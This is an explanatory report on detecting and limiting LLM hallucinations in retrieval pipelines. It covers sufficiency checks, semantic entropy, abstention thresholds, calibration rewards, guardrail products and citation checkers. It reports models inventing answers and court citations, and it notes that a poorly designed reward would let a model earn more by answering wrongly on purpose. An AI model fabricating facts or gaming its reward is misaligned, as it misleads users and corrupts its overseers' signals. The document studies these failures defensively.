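Search sometimes returns passages that are on the right subject but don't contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated these cases from ones in which the passages were sufficient, meaning that a plausible answer to the question follows from the information in them.

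For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille this weekend, it becomes sufficient.

A pipeline can apply the definition while running because doing so does not require knowing the right answer. Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example, and its labels matched human ones on 93% of 115 test items. A simpler method, which searched the passages for the text of the correct answer, matched on 81%, but it would not work on real customers' questions because the pipeline does not yet have the correct answers.

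Supplying passages made all three leading models tested less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages, but on only 18.6% with them. The rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Much of this was an improvement, because many of the passages contained the answer and overall accuracy rose. But when the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

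Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident. Related text also contains details that the model can use in a plausible answer. For example, if a customer asks about a warranty and the online shop's search finds only the returns policy, the model might turn the 30 days for returns into a 30-day warranty.

A pipeline that refused to answer whenever the passages were insufficient would lose many right answers, because the leading models were correct on 35% to 62% of such questions. Sometimes a model had learned the answer in training, or had learned all of it except one fact that the passages supplied. In other cases it guessed a yes-or-no question correctly, or the labeling model had made a mistake.

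Joren and colleagues therefore combined two signals: a smaller model's judgment of whether the passages were sufficient, and the answering model's estimate of how likely it was to be right. They used a simple statistical formula to turn these into a score, and the system abstained when the score fell below a chosen threshold. They compared this method with one that used only the answering model's confidence, with both answering the same share of questions.

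Combining the sufficiency signal with the confidence estimate raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percentage points in most cases. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, on questions that required combining facts from Wikipedia, the gain was over 5 points when the system answered about 70% of questions, or about 3.5 more right answers and 3.5 fewer wrong ones for every 100 questions asked. For Gemma 27B, a smaller model, the sufficiency signal added nothing to the confidence estimate on a harder set, where it answered only 18.4% of questions correctly. Training models to say "I don't know" worked less well because the retrained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

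Passages can be sufficient and still contain a wrong answer. The definition deliberately allows this because there is no way to check which answer is right while a pipeline is running. The shop's cancellation policy and last year's returns policy both contain a plausible answer to "Can I get my money back?" A sufficiency check could therefore catch the invented warranty but might well miss the wrongful refusal.

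### Fabricated citations in court

Court filings are the best-documented case of people relying on sources that a model made up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

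Charlotin has collected such cases since April 2025, and the database held 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). It leaves out allegations, with a few exceptions, and any fake that no court wrote about. A British tracker that reached 100 cases in October 2026 also includes suspected cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

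The number of cases grew quickly while models were improving. The database had 129 cases from 12 countries in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,455 a year later. The two trends are compatible, because the number of new cases depends on more than the models' error rate:

new cases = filings written with AI × share containing a fake × share of those that a court detects and writes about

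If the number of filings written with AI grows tenfold while the share containing a fake falls by four fifths, the number of cases still doubles. Use has certainly grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Courts and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fakes, and part of the early growth in the case count came from Charlotin's search for older cases.

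The people who file fakes may not be using the best models either. Hicks reports that most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, though more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), notes that people who cannot afford a lawyer depend on free or low-cost AI tools. A leading model's low error rate is little evidence of how often those tools make errors.

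In 2026 the number of new cases began to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and considers the total fairly small.

Some of that fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. Robert's figures imply a total of about 1,406 by the end of March and 1,841 by the end of June, or roughly 1,630 in mid-May. The database listed only 1,455 on May 17, so more than 150 cases from before that date have probably been added since. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. Decisions also come weeks or months after the filings they discuss, so the figures for 2026 partly reflect older models.

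An audit of every citation does not depend on courts. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Nonexistent references rose sharply after LLMs came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

Invented cases are the easiest of these errors to catch. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, offers a free tool that checks citations against a collection of more than 18 million. The tool cannot determine whether a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for, which takes a careful reading, or whether a later court has overturned it. A misread case is also harder for a judge to notice and to attribute to AI. If better search leads models to misread real cases instead of inventing false ones, the count of court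 cases involving AI errors will fall faster than the number of errors.

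## Estimating confidence and declining to answer

A pipeline with good sources will still produce some wrong answers, and it can withhold them only if it has a way to flag them as doubtful. Developers can estimate confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the model's stated confidence, the agreement among repeated answers, or the model's internal activations.

| Signal | Access it requires | Extra cost per answer |
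|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | The text of the reply | A few more tokens |
| Agreement among repeated answers | The text of several replies | Several more full answers, plus the work of comparing them |
| Activation probe | The network's internal activations | Almost none, once someone has trained the probe |

Some commercial services return only text, so a developer who wants to estimate confidence can run the finished answer through a separate open model and use that model's token probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty, which can be misleading if the two models differ in knowledge or style.

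Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. In the cathedral example, each way of beginning the right answer had a low probability, although their combined probability was higher than that of the wrong answer.

### Semantic entropy

Grouping answers by meaning avoids this problem. The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The model answers the same question several times with random sampling, and a program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. The program then calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

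semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of answers in one group. Errica and colleagues' sensitivity measure applies the same sum to answers from reworded prompts instead of repeated runs.

Suppose a customer asks the online shop how long the warranty on a pair of headphones lasts, and the model answers ten times. Six answers mean two years, three mean one year and one means 90 days. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the semantic entropy, for a total of about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

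This version needs only the text of the replies. The full version also uses their probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and using the probability of the token "True" as the score, averaged 0.698.

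The models in that comparison, such as Llama 2, are now old. Asking the model directly seemed to work better in larger models, so semantic entropy's advantage may be smaller today.

The program can also group answers incorrectly. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the program put them in separate groups and so gave the question a high doubt score.

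Longer replies take more computation to check because they contain more claims. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 claims, or about seven per biography. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Even with one question per claim, this requires about 21 extra answers per biography. The method worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

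### A false belief repeated ten times

Suppose the warranty lasts one year, but all ten answers mean two years. The answers form a single group with a share of 1, and ln 1 is 0, so the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers.

Farquhar and colleagues intend their method only for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. The method does not cover errors that a model learned from its training data and repeats consistently.

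A wrong document in the context can have the same effect as a false belief. If the refund pipeline has retrieved the cancellation policy and the shop repeats only the last stage, all ten drafts will probably refuse the refund, so the score will be 0 and the shop will miss the problem. If the shop repeats the whole pipeline, and four of the ten rewritten queries contain "cancelled", six replies will offer a refund and four will refuse it, and the score will be 0.67.

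Applying the method to single claims can create another blind spot. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) sampled 25 replies to each prompt and recorded whether each reply supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. The claim's score was the entropy of the proportions of replies in these three categories. A claim that nearly all the other replies contradict therefore scores close to 0, because those replies agree with one another. A developer who uses this version should also check whether the replies support or contradict the claim.

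In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) try to recover information that semantic entropy lacks. They group answers by meaning but use the model's raw scores instead of the probabilities the software computes from them. Raw scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do raw scores of 20 and 18. The conversion discards the overall level of the scores, which Ma and colleagues treat as a sign of confidence. They report significantly better detection across several tests, including where semantic entropy fails. Commercial services rarely provide the raw scores the method needs, and a firmly learned falsehood may well have high raw scores too.

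### Cheaper detectors

Generating ten answers to every question would make a busy pipeline slow and expensive. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy from fewer answers. Its method needed 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance, which would cut ten answers to about six.

In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) estimate confidence from a single answer. Their score combines the average uncertainty (entropy) over the answer's tokens with the highest uncertainty at any one token. The highest value matters because most tokens are nearly certain, so the average can hide one doubtful token. If a 50-token reply contains one name with an entropy of 1 and every other token has an entropy of 0, the average is only 0.02. They compare both values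 with reference data to make scores comparable across models. On eight question sets and ten models, they found no statistically significant difference between their score and methods that sample several answers.

That is a strong result for a method that needs little compute, but the score measures uncertainty, so it can miss errors the model makes confidently. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) combines several detectors, which can help when they miss different errors. If they all measure disagreement between answers, they would still miss an error that every answer shares.

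An activation probe is a small program that reads the numbers a network computes internally as it runs. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Developers usually train it on answers marked right or wrong, so it could in principle learn to detect consistent errors as well as unstable ones.

Probes have often learned patterns that hold only for their training questions. Farquhar and colleagues' comparison included a classifier of this kind, which had an average AUROC of 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from different datasets than the test questions. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. These probes worked better on new tasks than probes trained on correctness, and once trained, they didn't need repeated answers from the model.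 They were still less accurate than methods that use ten times as much computation. Like semantic entropy itself, they also miss errors that the model always repeats, because their training data labels those answers as certain.

### Choosing when to answer

A doubt score becomes useful when a developer sets a limit above which the system declines to answer or passes the question to a person. The developer can then measure the result by coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective error, the share of those answers that are wrong.

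Suppose the shop calculates the semantic entropy for 100 questions with known answers and tries four limits:

| Highest score allowed | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 75 | 25 | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 68 | 12 | 20 | 80% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5 | 40 | 60% | 8% |
| 0 | 38 | 2 | 60 | 40% | 5% |

The warranty question has a score of 0.90, so the pipeline answers it if the limit is 1.0 and sends it to a person if the limit is 0.5.

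Each time the limit is tightened, more right answers are lost for each wrong answer prevented. Introducing the limit of 1.0 prevents 13 wrong answers and loses 7 right ones. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0 prevents only 3 more wrong answers and loses another 17 right ones. The last 2 wrong answers have a score of 0, so only declining every question would prevent them.

The best limit depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, the limit of 1.0 gives the highest total, 56 points. If it loses three times as many, the limit of 0.5 is best, with 40 points, and having no limit gives 0.

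Kalai and colleagues' remedy of abstaining when two answers disagree had a similar effect on Gemini 3 Pro. The share of questions it answered fell from about 99% to 70%, and its error rate on those it answered fell from about 28% to 13%.

Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results work out to a selective error (the share of attempted answers that are wrong) of 76% for o4-mini and 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the questions. A model that declines often can still get many of its remaining answers wrong if it declines the wrong questions or the test is very hard.

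### What a conformal guarantee covers

The shop might want more assurance than a good result on 100 test questions. Conformal methods are statistical procedures that set the limit to keep the expected error rate below a target. They work with any doubt score, but a poor one will make the system decline more questions.

For a target on wrong answers, the shop picks the loosest limit that satisfies:

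(wrong answers in the test + 1) / (number of test questions + 1) ≤ target

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong. With a target of 10%, the limit of 1.0 fails because 13/101 is 12.9%, but the limit of 0.5 passes because 6/101 is 5.9%. With a target of 2%, even the limit of 0 fails because 3/101 is 3.0%, so the shop would have to decline every question.

The guarantee covers the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, which is lower than the selective error, the share of given answers that are wrong. At the limit of 0.5, 5% of all questions get a wrong answer and the selective error is 8%. Guaranteeing the selective error would require a different conformal procedure.

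It is also an average over many samples of test questions and all kinds of customer. Suppose that, at this limit, the system gives a wrong answer to 2% of questions about returns and 32% of questions about warranties. If nine questions in ten are about returns and the rest are about warranties, the overall rate is 5%, even though customers asking about warranties get wrong answers far more often.

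The proof requires the test questions and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties. After a sale on electronics, half of the shop's questions might be about warranties. The overall rate would then be 17%, above the 10% target, although the model and the limit had not changed. A new model version, revised policies or a different search program can also break the assumption. The shop would have to collect new test questions and choose the limit again.

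### Training a model to state its confidence

A developer who can retrain the model can try to improve the confidence signal. Reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to earn higher scores. The usual reward counts only right answers, so it encourages guessing, just as accuracy tests do.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a confidence figure with each answer and changed the reward to:

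reward = r − (q − r)²

Here r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. With a confidence of 0.5, a right answer scores 0.75 and a wrong one scores −0.25. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

If a model states confidence q in an answer whose true chance of being right is p, its expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected reward. When confidence is stated accurately, the expected reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

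Some other penalties would break this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.5 would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model could earn more by being wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to give the model good reason to be unsure. They compared RLCR with ordinary training and with other ways of getting a confidence figure from the ordinarily trained model. They also tested all the methods on six unfamiliar sets of questions, including trivia, science and mathematics.

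| Source of the confidence figure | AUROC, familiar questions | AUROC, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary training, linear probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary training, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
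| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right, after sorting the answers into ten bands by confidence. The ordinarily trained model answered 63.0% of the familiar questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37. It probably gave close to 100% confidence almost every time, because 0.63 and 0.37 add up to 1 and its stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

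RLCR nearly eliminated this overconfidence on familiar questions, where its accuracy was 62.1%, less than a percentage point below that of ordinary training. On unfamiliar questions, its accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 53.9% for ordinary training.

A model can have low calibration error even if its confidence scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that stated 62% confidence for every answer, and was right 62% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but a developer couldn't use its scores to choose which answers to hold back. Its average squared error would be about 0.24. RLCR's was 0.21 on familiar questions, only a little better than stating the same confidence every time.

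RLCR's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar questions, where its AUROC barely fell, while AUROC fell by 0.12 for the token probabilities and 0.08 for the classifier. But RLCR's calibration error rose to 0.21, so a threshold of 80% confidence could let through many more errors on a new subject than a developer would expect.

More training on how to express doubt is not always better. Damani and colleagues first trained a mathematics version of the model on 500 worked examples that included an analysis of uncertainty. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects fell significantly, possibly because the extra training overwrote some of what it had learned.

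With RLCR, the developer sets a confidence threshold for abstaining after training. TruthRL, also from 2025, trains the model itself to abstain. Its reward subtracts wrong answers from right ones, like AA-Omniscience's net score, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. On 100 questions where the model has a 40% chance of being right, following this rule perfectly would avoid 60 wrong answers and lose 40 right ones. A hospital and a trivia app would want different trade-offs. They could use the same RLCR model with different thresholds, whereas a reward like TruthRL's builds one threshold into the training.

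### The figures for GPT-6.1 Terra

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work, on October 26, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* describes it as "a significant step up on factuality and coding" from GPT-5.6 Terra. Crónica Viva's *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026) gives error rates on an internal OpenAI test of 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 16.7% for GPT-6.1 Terra.

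Both models ran at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model reasons before it answers. The 37-point fall is therefore a difference between two models and does not measure the effect of more reasoning, a better prompt or an added abstention rule.

Crónica Viva does not report how many questions each model declined. If the rates are shares of all questions, and GPT-5.6 Terra answered every one, it was right on 46.4%. GPT-6.1 Terra could then have reached its 16.7% rate either by giving the same number of right answers and declining 36.9% of the questions, or by answering everything and getting 83.3% right. In the first case, a person would have to answer more than a third of the questions from the shop's customers.

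Figures from a company's internal tests can also change after publication. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Within about three hours, OpenAI changed these figures to 2% and 9.4%, so the reported reduction between the two models rose from 66% to 79%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to give its best estimate of the available models' performance.

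## Checks between stages

A doubt score cannot reveal an error that a model repeats every time. A check can, if it compares the output with something outside the model, such as a rule, a source or a person's knowledge. Vendors often sell such checks as guardrails, and a pipeline can run one after any stage. The errors a check can catch depend on what it compares the output with:

| Check | What it can establish | An error it catches in the refund pipeline | An error it misses |
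|---|---|---|---|
| Schema or constrained decoding | The output has the right form | The decision field contains "probably" instead of "yes" or "no" | The field contains "no" for a customer who qualifies |
| Rules and recalculation | Particular values are right | The model counts 35 days since delivery instead of 25 | The draft promises free return postage, which no rule covers |
| Entailment model | A source supports the statement | The draft adds a 10% restocking fee | The refusal follows from the wrong policy |
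| LLM judge | The reply is plausible and well written | The draft answers a question about warranties | The draft promises the money in two working days, which is plausible but false |
| Formal logic | The decision agrees with encoded rules | The draft refuses a refund 25 days after delivery | An earlier stage recorded the wrong delivery date, so the refusal agrees with the rule |
| Human review | Whatever the reviewer knows and has time to check | A reviewer who knows both policies overturns the wrongful refusal | A reviewer who receives only the draft and the cancellation policy approves it |

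### Form and values

A schema lists the fields an output must contain and their types. A program can check a finished output against the schema, or it can enforce the schema during generation through constrained decoding. At each step of constrained decoding, the software rules out every token that would break the format, and the model selects from the remaining tokens.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. All outputs fitted the schema with constrained decoding, compared with 79% to 100% without it, depending on the model. Some models had been writing prices as text, such as "$4.98", and constrained decoding made them write the correct numbers instead.

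The constraints could not supply content that a model had left out. One task required a web search and an email. Even with constraints, the smallest model requested only the search, because the schema accepted a list with one action. Another model requested both, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Larger models also produce output that fits the required format but contains wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts into a fixed format. Nearly all the outputs fitted the schema, but the best model got 83.0% of the values right from ordinary text, 67.2% from scanned documents and 23.7% from meeting transcripts. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the expected answer was "American". The researchers also turned reasoning off where they could, and the models predate the current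 generation.

Constrained decoding can make the contents of the output worse. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), it helped some weaker models but cut the accuracy of Hermes 4 405B, a large open model, from 92.5% to 35.0%. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that commercial services sometimes rejected complicated schemas, or accepted them and extracted less accurately. This may be because an unconstrained model can skip a difficult field and still get the others right.

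Checking values requires a trusted record or a calculation. An ordinary program can count the days since delivery without error, but searching the context for a value is much less reliable. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) examined the values that models passed to software tools. About 51% of the unsupported values appeared somewhere in the conversation, and about 27% of the supported ones did not appear word for word. If a customer mentions two orders, the wrong order number would pass such a search. A better rule would accept only the number of the order that contains the headphones.

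Developers sometimes put a rule in the prompt instead of enforcing it with a program. *GROUND* (2026) compared the two approaches on 100 invented business questions that a model had to turn into database queries. Without enforcement, every system broke data-access rules on 25% to 78% of questions, even when the prompt contained exact definitions of the business terms. A program that tested each query and sent failures back to the model eliminated these violations. The enforced rules also held when the researchers tried to break them, but the model still occasionally made up a plausible business measure that no rule covered.

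### Support in a source

An entailment model takes two texts and classifies the first as implying the second, contradicting it or doing neither. The shop could give it the retrieved policy and each sentence of the draft in turn. These models are usually small and need little compute.

The checkers' mistakes follow patterns. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) found that they wrongly flagged very short answers, such as "Queen Margrethe II", and passed fluent but made-up claims, such as "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama". *StepGap* (2026) examined 13 errors that its checker had missed. In six, the source matched the answer only at a different level of detail, such as a year where the question asked for a full date. The checker also wrongly flagged conclusions that combined several facts, because it compared each sentence with only part of the evidence. For example, the refund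 reply "You are within the 30 days" depends on both the policy and the delivery record, so a checker that receives only the policy may flag it even when it is correct.

Entailment scores can also be a poor substitute for a careful reader. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared them with human ratings of faithfulness on 51 pairs of clinical trial summaries. The best entailment score had a correlation of only 0.30 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Agreement was weakest for unsupported claims, which such a check should catch.

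### Judges, encoded rules and people

An LLM judge is a model instructed to grade an output. If it has the sources, it can check whether they support the output, as an entailment model does. Otherwise it can assess little more than plausibility. *GSAR* (2026) describes RAGAS, an open-source tool that has an LLM split an answer into separate statements and calculates the share that the retrieved text supports. Examples can improve a judge's accuracy. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that, on a difficult set of summaries, a judge given human-labeled examples of hallucinations reached 77.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 65.2% for a judge with a standard prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on good outputs and its accuracy on bad ones, so guessing would give 50%.

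For a formal logic check, someone first encodes the policy as a rule that a refund is due if the goods were delivered no more than 30 days ago. A model translates the draft into the same terms. A program called an SMT solver then checks whether all the statements can be true together. "Delivered 25 days ago" and "no refund due" cannot both be true under this rule, so the solver rejects the draft.

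The solver's reasoning is exact, but a person or model may encode the policy wrongly, and a model may misread the draft. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *bedrock guardrails* links to an AWS post that advertises a figure of "up to 99%". This is the vendor's own claim and a maximum, not a typical result.

Human reviewers can use knowledge that nobody has put into the system, such as a policy change announced that morning. But their time is limited, so a shop will usually send them only the replies that an automatic check has flagged. Whether this works depends on what share of the flagged replies are actually wrong.

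### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 2% of the pipeline's replies contain an error, and a check catches 90% of the errors but wrongly flags 5% of the good replies. Out of 10,000 replies:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good replies | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms, about 27%, are true. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are 49 times as many correct replies as wrong ones.

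Catching every error would raise the share of correct alarms only to 29%. To raise that share to 90%, the check would have to flag no more than about 0.2% of good replies. In a worse pipeline, with errors in 20% of replies, 82% of the unchanged check's alarms would be correct.

A test in which half the outputs are wrong overstates how reliable a tool's alarms will be when errors are rarer. Ermut's *AI Hallucination Detection Tools*, a comparison from June 2026, reported accuracies of 91% for W&B Weave and 90% for Arize Phoenix on 50 correct and 50 hallucinated answers. If a tool with 91% accuracy missed 9% of hallucinated answers and flagged 9% of correct ones, only 17% of its alarms would be right when 2% of outputs were wrong.

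*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a drop of this kind. Its detector's F1 score fell from 0.763 on a mixed set of outputs to about 0.40 on the outputs of two models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are right, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A check with low precision can still be useful. A person who reviewed the 670 flagged replies would find 180 errors, compared with about 13 in 670 replies chosen at random.

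### Citation checkers and recent papers

Scientific conferences face this problem when they screen papers for fabricated references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a test of 2,526 references with 14 kinds of error, such as invented papers, swapped authors and titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. The test covers only the details of a reference, not whether the cited paper supports the claim.

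The last column below applies the detection and false-alarm rates to a set of references of which 2% are faulty, which the researchers consider realistic for a conference:

| Checker | Faulty references flagged | Real references flagged | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
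| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more faulty references, but it still flagged almost half of the real ones. It tended to flag a reference when even one database had no match, and individual databases often lack real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack the paper or its details conflict, and sending it to a human reviewer when a single database lacks it.

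The combination in the last row similarly uses a program called bibtex-updater to settle the clear cases and a model with search tools to examine the rest. The researchers developed the program alongside the test, so they treat its results as an upper bound.

Most of the models raised many more false alarms on papers published after their training data ended. On 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, eight models wrongly flagged between 60% and 89%, including GPT-5.1, whose false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%. They apparently treated unfamiliar papers as fabricated.

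Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training data were more recent, did not show this rise. They wrongly flagged 7.3% and 12.0% of the newer papers, almost the same as their rates on older papers in the same round of tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another recent model, did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models may have become better at telling unfamiliar papers from fabricated ones, or they may have encountered the newer papers in training. A further test of Opus 4.7 pointed towards better judgment, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary. The hosted models also changed over time. When the researchers repeated the test on older papers in September, Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate had risen to 15%, from about 7% in May.

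Dedicated tools have the same weakness. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five of them on 104 references, 33 of which they had manually identified as faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good ones but missed 15 faulty ones. Some false alarms arose because the software misread references in PDF files. About 47% of RefChecker's alarms were correct in this sample, where almost a third of the references were faulty. If only 2% were faulty and the tool's error rates stayed the same, about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

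### Tests of guardrail products

Much of the published evidence on commercial hallucination checks comes from companies that sell competing ones. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tested products from Microsoft, Google, AWS and Vectara, two open-source tools and the company's own product on 483 answers to medical questions. It reports 94.4% accuracy for Blue Guardrails' product and 53.6% to 62.3% for the others. Flagging every answer would have scored about 45%, so flagging none would have scored about 55%, higher than the lowest score in the test.

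Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* also ranks the company's own product first, with a score of 0.77. But it gives 0.75 to MiniCheck, one of the open-source tools that did little better than chance in the other comparison. Each company chose its own test material, so neither ranking is a reliable guide to how the products would perform for an online shop.

Shelf, a company that sells knowledge management software, tested Microsoft's groundedness check by giving it answers that belonged to other questions or had otherwise been rearranged. The check caught 35% of these answers, and 73% of its flags were correct.

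Academic tests of guardrails may measure something other than factual errors. *Poly-Guard* (2025) gives AWS's Bedrock Guardrail an average F1 score of 0.283 on one set of examples, but these concern breaches of the EU's AI Act. AWS's own documentation, *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, states that the "Classic" tier does not support conversational use, so a shop should not rely on it for a chat assistant.

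A shop can run its own test by having people label a few hundred real replies, including some that the check passed. Labeling only the flagged replies would measure false alarms but not missed errors.

### What should follow an alarm

The simplest response is to block the reply. In the example with 10,000 replies, this would stop 180 wrong replies and withhold 490 good ones. That may be acceptable before an irreversible payment, but it would be a poor choice for routine questions.

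Retrying works well when the error was random and the check is reliable, but badly when the model usually makes the same mistake. Suppose a message is so misleading that 90% of drafts are wrong. With the same check, 9% of drafts are wrong and pass, and 9.5% are right and pass. If the pipeline retries until a draft passes, the customer gets a wrong reply about 49% of the time. The shop should therefore limit the number of retries and change something each time, for example by telling the model which rule the draft broke or by running the search again.

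A check can correct an error automatically only if it has the right answer. A date calculator can replace 35 days with 25, and the handoff checks in Singh and Pawar's experiment could supply correct figures because they had reference values. An entailment model can identify the restocking fee as unsupported but cannot supply the real terms. The pipeline could delete the sentence about the fee, provided the rest of the reply still makes sense.

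The response can also depend on the type of fault. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes a system that marks a claim as an error if the context contradicts it and as unverifiable if the context neither supports nor contradicts it. In the shop, a contradiction could trigger a new draft, while an unsupported promise could go to a person.

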